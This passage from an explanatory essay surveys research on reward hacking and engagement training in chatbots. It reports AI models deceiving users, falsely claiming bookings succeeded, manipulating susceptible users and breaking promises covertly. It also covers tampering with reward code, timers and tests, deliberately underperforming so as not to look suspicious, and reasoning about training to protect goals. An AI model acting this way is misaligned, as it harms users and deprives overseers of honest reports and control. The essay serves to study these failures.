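Whether more capable chatbots over-optimise more is still unclear, and the models compared here are all far from superintelligence. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found almost the same gap between apparent and true quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this result alongside conflicting evidence. In some other tasks, more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, ending with higher scores and worse real results. But when chatbots were trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

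The damage from ordinary over-optimisation can also be mild. Bukharin and colleagues trained a chatbot for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and it often still wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The experiment produced nothing like Mink's garbled strings, and researchers have had to search deliberately to find nonsense that scores well.

### Gibberish with high scores

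Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find replies that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. This attack showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to replies without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the reward model.

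Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, went further by searching among texts with no meaning. Their main target was a reward model that had come first on RewardBench 2, a public test. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.48 points. Gibberish from a model trained to attack it averaged 33.64 in one version of the experiment and 43.78 in another. In the second version, all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. For example, when the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

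The high scores depended on particular patterns in the text, not just on its being unfamiliar, since random strings averaged −3.42. Sometimes a small change lowered the score sharply. In the first version of the experiment, cutting the gibberish from 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,792 reduced its average score from over 30 to about 7.

A chatbot would be unlikely to learn to write such text in normal training. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and set up the search to work with gibberish from the start. Suppose a chatbot trained with the penalty learned to write a particular string of 2,048 tokens every time, and its starting model would have given each token a one-in-a-thousand chance. The divergence would be about 14,000. Even with β as low as 0.01, the penalty would be 141 points, far more than the 26 points the gibberish gained over GPT-5's answers. The chatbot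 would also have to produce the string before training could reinforce it.

Developers can repair some of these faults. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their misleading replies to the comparisons, marked as the worse choice, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds their attack stopped working, and chatbots could train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before they got worse. But the method can't find replies that both reward models overrate.

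### SolidGoldMagikarp

The string that Yudkowsky and Soares borrowed for Mink has a different history. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". Other strange tokens made an earlier GPT-3 model evade the question, spell out unrelated words or insult the user. People now call these strings glitch tokens.

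A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers compile before they train the model. Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the odd tokens to a Reddit forum whose members take turns counting upwards. The most active members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. The developers then probably filtered those posts out of the training text, so these tokens almost never appeared in it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) likewise defines glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or fully absent from training.

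The original strings mostly stopped causing trouble in later models, but the general problem remains. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers also tested every token in two smaller models, asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. About 17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% of those in Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test. This is a broad definition of a glitch, and many of the failures are mundane. In one example, a model given "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts, but with a space after "fort" it correctly describes a library of icons.

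Glitch tokens are therefore weak evidence for the story about Mink. A model learns almost nothing about them in training, and they confuse it. None of these studies found that a glitch token causes an unusually strong response in some part of the model that detects good conversation. Another part of Rumbelow and Watkins's post comes closer to the story, describing a technique that starts with a random image and adjusts it to maximize an image classifier's "goldfish" output. The result has scales and fins but isn't a picture of any one goldfish. They applied a similar method to language models and found odd jumbles of words that made a chosen next word as likely as possible.

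### Whether nonsense could beat conversation

Zhang and colleagues' results establish one part of the Mink story, that a network can judge ordinary replies well and still give its highest scores to text nobody would want. An internal engagement detector would also be a network trained on a limited range of conversations, so some inputs would probably fool it too, but they would be hard to predict. Bukharin and colleagues found that replies which fooled one reward model fooled others only weakly or not at all, so knowing what fools the company's reward model might reveal little about what would fool a detector inside the chatbot.

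The claim that the chatbot would seek out these inputs needs further support. In the experiments, the attacking model received a score for every attempt, and training strengthened whatever raised that score. A released chatbot with fixed weights would have to do the searching itself, as a planner that relies on a learned evaluator might. Choosing the highest-rated of many imagined futures is the same procedure as keeping the best of n replies, and the more futures the chatbot compared, the more likely it would be to choose one that the detector overrated. Over-optimisation would then occur in the chatbot's planning, with no KL penalty to limit it unless its makers had built one in.

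The chatbot would presumably also know that the highest-scoring future was full of gibberish. Whether it chose that future anyway would depend on what else influenced its choices. If several internal detectors had to agree, a string that fooled one might not fool the others. This would be a partial safeguard at best, since Bukharin and colleagues note that combining several reward models slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. The garbled version of Mink is possible on this evidence, but it needs a planner that searches very widely and relies on a single learned score.

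### Rewarding the means

A reward model can also go wrong over perfectly ordinary conversation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give some credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. This sounds harmless, since people do value progress. Their example has three states, and a chatbot can illustrate it:

- **Quiet:** the user has no problem to solve. The true reward is 0, and this state lasts 100 steps on average.
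- **Discussion:** the user talks about a problem. The true reward is −1 a step, because it takes up the user's time.
- **Solution:** the problem is solved. The true reward is 20, and the user then goes quiet again.

A chatbot that moves on from discussion to solution earns 19 points every 102 steps. Now suppose the learned reward is right about everything except discussion, which it values at 1:

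| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Solve each problem | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Discuss one problem forever | −1 | 1 |

The chatbot that maximises the learned reward never solves anything and earns the lowest possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the quiet state lasts long enough. They expect the same problem wherever the best outcome can't be repeated often and a step towards it is easy to prolong, but have not proved this in general.

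A reward model trained on people's choices can easily end up measuring how promising a state is instead of how good it is in itself. Van Roy (2025) gives the example, in his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person shown two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure will prefer the one in which it gets closer. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip, so it treats getting closer as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and single-step clips, this method learns only how promising each state is, not how good it is. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

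This happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. One possible remedy is to model people's choices as depending on both the reward within a clip and the prospects at its end, and to learn the two separately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate them perfectly.

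Engagement is a means in this sense. People mostly talk to a chatbot to get something, such as an answer, a finished piece of work or some comfort, and a user who gets it may leave. Marklund and colleagues describe an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that makes a similar mistake. Good treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer, until they no longer need a therapist. If the learned reward credits each short success, the AI can collect reward indefinitely by never asking for a longer one, but it would get no more from a patient it had cured.

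The therapist's developers wanted to cure people, but their reward was slightly off. A company that rewards its chatbot for each minute of conversation does so whether or not the conversation helps. Such training favours a chatbot that keeps a problem almost solved, which it can do without gibberish or access to the log. As long as the company counts only real users, the chatbot still needs people, much as the Mink with cages does. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would notice a therapist that never cured anyone and correct that fault, though the AI might then settle on some other intermediate step. A provider that judged its chatbot by minutes of conversation might not consider this a fault.

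## What training on engagement and user approval has produced

Several companies have used engagement or approval to shape real chatbots, and researchers have tested the same kind of training in controlled experiments. These systems are the nearest real cases to the chatbot in the thought experiment, although none was close to superintelligent and none could edit its own log or create its own users.

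### Keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled each reply by whether the user kept talking and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They trained small reward models to predict these labels. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

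In a 30-day test, they gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none. The table gives the change relative to having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

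In other tests, chats were up to about 70% longer. Selecting replies only for continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in returning users, so even two ordinary measures of engagement favour different replies. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the users were better off.

These scores never changed the chatbot's own weights, so the chatbot can't have acquired a goal from them. The experiment shows which replies keep people talking, and training on the same scores would probably make those replies more common. Irvine and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards such training.

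### Hearts and thumbs

Researchers at Meta did change a chatbot's weights, using the hearts that users can give its replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but the researchers found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety.

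Users gave 9.7% more hearts to a chatbot trained with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0.1 on hearts than to a version trained without the heart reward. Raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 increased the gain to 28%. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, so the heart reward model sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores.

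When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the chatbot began repeating "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. A chatbot rewarded for each minute of conversation would also be trained on engagement, but it would learn to avoid goodbyes.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more prone to flatter and agree with users, a fault known as sycophancy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It finished releasing the update on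 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. User approval influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that human designers, like training algorithms, can optimise for engagement.

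The update combined several changes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would discourage crude flattery, but it could also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

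### Picking out susceptible users

A chatbot can have a good average rating while harming a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before these rounds, the model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the study's situations.

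Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when a user in a therapy-like chat wanted it to. In another situation, where a flight booking failed but the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. The researchers found similar changes in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

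They then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, so that the other 98% gave good ratings only for sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from cues about their character and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. Suppose, for illustration, that sensible advice gets a rating of 0.6 from everyone, while encouragement gets 0.9 from susceptible users and 0.1 from the rest. The average rating would be 0.116 if the model encouraged everyone, 0.6 if it gave everyone sensible advice, and 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606 if it encouraged only the susceptible users. The overall average would hardly reveal the targeting, but ratings from susceptible users would rise by 0.3, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

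The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's results on standard safety tests but did little in the therapy chats, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data was more effective and stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

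Williams and colleagues trained their models without real users and chose situations where they expected trouble. They also used conversations of only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable. Their results therefore don't show how common such manipulation is in commercial chatbots, but they do show that approval training can produce manipulation nobody intended if a few people reward it.

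### Social reward hacking

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for a broader version of this problem. An AI does this when it uses social cues, such as warmth or flattery, to shape what users want and how they see things, and this earns it short-term reward but harms their long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. This can happen without the AI or the user intending it.

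One of their examples is Replika, a companion app whose chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting it. Even without such pleading, users' attachment can make a system harder to switch off, and some users of companion apps have grieved when a service closed. But a company might deliberately design a chatbot to discourage deletion, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did or whether training produced the behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tries to infer, from transcripts of real companion chatbots, which reward function would best explain their replies. That function may not be the one the company used.

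*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of how relationship-building by a chatbot affects people. The trial used versions of a language model whose internal activity had been altered to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

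Attachment, by contrast, increased. Users of the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, though it is much milder. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study.

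The researchers steered the model directly, so the trial can't show that engagement training produces such behaviour. It suggests that ratings collected after a single chat overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. Moderate warmth also worked better than extreme warmth, so training on engagement might produce a chatbot that feels fairly normal.

Other evidence is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust. But *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot use people were assigned had no significant effect. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because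 lonely people talk to chatbots more.

### Making users easier to engage

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles each person sees, have optimised for engagement for much longer than chatbots. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by learning more about its users or by changing them, or the mix of people who use it, so that their clicks are easier to predict.

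In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simple simulation of the first kind of change. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Each right-wing article makes the user more partisan, which raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles, up to 75%.

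If the recommender shows only left-wing articles, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose that each right-wing article shown raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles by 5 percentage points, a figure invented for this example. Showing seven right-wing articles first yields only 0.7 clicks, but the remaining 23 left-wing articles then yield 23 × 0.75 = 17.25, for a total of about 18. A recommender that maximized only the next click would never show the first right-wing article, because a left-wing article would yield 0.3 more expected clicks at that step.

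In the simulation, a standard reinforcement learning program learned to test which side a user was on, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and finally serve what the user had become more likely to click. It left centrists alone because it could not change them. A cruder program with no polarising strategy earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept ending in the polarising strategy.

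Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and argue that it is not reward tampering, because the rule that turns clicks into points stays the same. The user is part of the environment that the system acts on. An agent that judges by its current reward function therefore has no reason to avoid user tampering, since that function rewards making people click more. Rewarding the system according to a fixed model of the user's tastes might help, but the system would then poorly serve anyone whose interests had changed naturally.

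In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used another simulation to measure how far such changes might go. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Its selections scored −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes, against 1.99 for the other recommender's. Adding a penalty for unwanted changes cut the first recommender's engagement score to 5.28 but raised its score on users' original tastes to 6.21.

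Krueger and colleagues found in a toy news service that making a system short-sighted is not a complete safeguard. Each of 20 recommenders learned only to predict the next click, but the experimenters regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Recommenders that happened to make their users more predictable tended to remain. Users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster than they did without this selection. A company that keeps whichever chatbot update does best with users could be running a similar process without knowing it.

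All three studies built the influence on users into the simulation, so they show only that a learning system can find and exploit such an influence if it exists. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes several researchers' later attempts to model the process better, either from theories of how opinions change or from data.

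The closest evidence from a real platform is a large randomised field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A temporary content moderation campaign changed what users engaged with. The recommender adapted by changing what it showed them, which kept engagement higher after the campaign ended. This shows that a feedback loop between users and a recommender can have lasting effects. But the campaign started the change, and the experiment does not show that the recommender had learned to alter people's preferences to engage them.

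### When users are the only source of reward

In every chatbot case here, the system kept dealing with its users, or with programs standing in for them, even when its replies harmed them, because it had no other way to get reward. Chai's reward model favoured replies that kept someone typing, and Meta's chatbot could get a high score only by writing replies that people would mark with a heart. Neither system could open user accounts itself or add hearts to the records.

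Under these conditions, a chatbot would have kept talking to users whether it valued people, eager messages or the recorded score, so the fact that these chatbots did so doesn't show which of these they valued. The failures are more informative, since a chatbot that repeats goodbyes to collect hearts has evidently not learned to value good conversation above all. But they don't show whether it would seek hearts from people, hearts from bots or just a high number.

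In the study by Williams and colleagues, language models supplied the ratings, so no people took part in the training. The chatbot learned to manipulate whatever wrote to it like a user. Nothing in that training could have taught it to prefer a person to a convincing imitation, and developers have commercial reasons to use simulated users, which are cheaper than real ones. This gives only weak support to the version of Mink that replaces its users with artificial partners, because the chatbot never had a choice of partners and so never showed a preference.

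The recommenders in the toy news service came closer to having a choice, because they could affect which kinds of people kept using it. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user. Bots that always clicked as predicted would be an even easier audience, and a system selected in the same way might drift towards them if they were available. The extra drift caused by selection appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so finding none in weaker systems would not have ruled it out in stronger ones.

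More capable systems could also be more loyal to people than this suggests, because a chatbot might form a lasting attachment to real users during training and keep it after gaining other options. To test this, researchers would have to offer an engagement-trained chatbot both real users and artificial ones that earned the same reward, then make the artificial ones slightly more rewarding and see whether it switched to them.

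## Experiments on reward-seeking and reward tampering in language models

A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever the grader rewards good service. To tell them apart, researchers have to make what the users want conflict with what the grader rewards and see which the model follows. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the most direct experiment of this kind with OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

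### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test for reward-seeking by stating in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but this works badly because capable models often recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that graders would reward siding with the user, so it appeared loyal to users while seeking the grader's reward.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented news articles, academic papers, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as though certain facts were true. In one transcript, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks in code as a matter of core values. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, so a model can't simply copy the behaviour from them.

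Teaching a model about one party's preference was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and then uses them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style.

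The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers double quotation marks and the developer single ones, and another copy to believe the reverse. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

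Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, G is the grader, D is the developer or another rival party, and each rate is how often that copy's code has the feature. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Any existing tendency to use double quotation marks would affect both copies and largely cancel out.

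To average over many tests, the researchers replace each rate p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the gap becomes 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 60% raises them by only half.

### Following the grader more as training continued

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the o3 that the public used. They compared four parties in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control because it should have little influence on a model. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination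 of six pairs of parties, three features of programming style and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party the grader disagreed with. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, as when users disagreed with the leadership. Those gaps should have grown too if the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and tests with moral dilemmas.

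Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

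| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that an honest reply would fail the grader's tests, so it made the promise and then used the tool anyway, without telling the supervisor. A similar pattern appeared in another test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

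The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents. The model was already breaking most of its promises, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers could take some comfort in a model that behaves well when it thinks good behaviour will be rewarded, but its honesty would last only as long as it held that belief.

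### How far to trust the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap reflects what a model pursues by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party each time. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suggest that its training had not worked very well and that the original model already favoured the grader. This may be right, but their evidence about the original model comes from the same measure, and a bias in the documents could also produce that apparent preference.

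Such a bias could not easily explain why the gap grew during the o3 run, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents. It also could not explain the results for two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On one feature of programming style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less strongly.

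The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so a model that had learned one way to cheat had also become more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preference in loops. This supports the argument that a habit of working out what earns reward can spread from one task to another. It is less clear how worrying the unmodified model's 33 points are. Most models would have little reason to think that loop style mattered to OpenAI's leadership, so siding with the grader meant giving up nothing important.

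The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, and models did not always recall the new beliefs while programming. More capable models might recognize the beliefs as planted and hide how they would otherwise have acted.

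The grader gap also doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. An engagement chatbot that wanted approval for its own sake would have a reason to take control of whatever gives approval. One that wanted it as a means would lose interest once it no longer needed approval, and what happened to its users would depend on its other goal. Even wanting approval for its own sake is not quite the same as wanting a reward signal. A model that writes code to suit its grader might be pursuing a favourable verdict, passed tests or a high number, and any of these goals would lead it to use the same quotation marks.

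Researchers could adapt the method to engagement. One copy of a chatbot would learn that the company's log counts conversations with bots, although the developers want it to talk to people. The other would learn that the log counts only conversations with people, although the developers are happy for it to talk to bots. If each copy chose the partners its log counted, whether the chatbot talked to people would depend on how the company kept its records.

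### Models that reason about graders and training

Some models write about graders in their reasoning without being prompted to. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. When a user asked one late checkpoint for a random odd number, it noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

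Metagaming is reasoning about tests and oversight that lie outside the task itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that it makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. For example, it may decide that it should follow every instruction when the intended answer is to refuse a dangerous one. According to OpenAI, by the end of o3's training for capability, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers found it difficult to tell whether the model thought its alignment was being tested.

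A model can also keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their output to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It seems to have weighed its score against the risk that someone would investigate, much as Baum's analysis of imperfect monitors would predict.

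A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know that an exam is being marked and still care about the subject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the awareness detected in the model was usually a passive belief that someone would grade the work. The model appeared to act to satisfy the grader only in some cases.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo, October 2026) describes transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights. The model occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the tasks did not mention training.

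GLM-5.3, a language model trained by ordinary methods, looked ahead to protect its goals, much as people do when they refuse heroin. Højmark and Newman add that it seemed to believe its developers intended those goals. The same reasoning could protect a bad goal if a model behaved well in training only to avoid correction. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking. If so, a system that starts out attending to reward may come to manage reward for the sake of its other goals.

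OpenAI describes similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered this effect and went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. A simple reward-seeker would not ask for a negative reward unless it expected a grader to reward the request.

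### From flattery to tampering

None of this shows a model changing its own reward. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested for that in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks in which cheating became gradually more serious. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the model on a task it hadn't been trained on, in which it could access the code that computed its own reward.

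The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparable model that had not gone through the series never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

A rate of about 0.14% is low, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead towards tampering. But a chatbot that tampered at that rate would do so about 1,400 times in a million training conversations, often enough that training could reinforce it. We could not then argue that the chatbot would never try tampering. The study gives no reason to think that a model trained only on engagement would reach such a rate, though the model in the study did start with flattery.

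Unlike Africa and Ting's self-grading models, Denison's model had to choose to edit a file it didn't need to touch, which is much closer to what people usually mean by tampering.

Later evidence came from ordinary frontier models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on difficult programming and research tasks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was told to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the timing so that the program only appeared fast. When METR asked o3 in ten separate trials whether this was what the user would have wanted, it answered no every time.

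Interfering with a timer tampers with the information a reward function receives, so it corresponds to editing the log of minutes. The model o3 did this during a test, when no training was taking place and so no reward would change its weights. A habit learned in training could explain this, as could a desire for a good score in any setting. In either case, o3 tried to raise its score when it knew the user wanted something else.

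Later models continued to cheat. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, which Højmark and colleagues cite, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In some cases, the model extracted information about a task's hidden tests.

A model can break a rule without seeking reward. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 had to find weaknesses that the testers had planted in publicly available code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and using it broke no rule. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as a form of reward hacking. But a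 model may have difficulty not repeating text it has memorised, and it could have broken the rule without considering a grader. Irregular's warning about training seems sounder. If developers reward correct answers without checking how the model reached them, they will also reinforce the rule-breaking.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model some information about possible cheats and then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to those tasks. When asked to work on software for AI safety research, it tried to weaken the software in 12% of attempts.

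Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks was more effective. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

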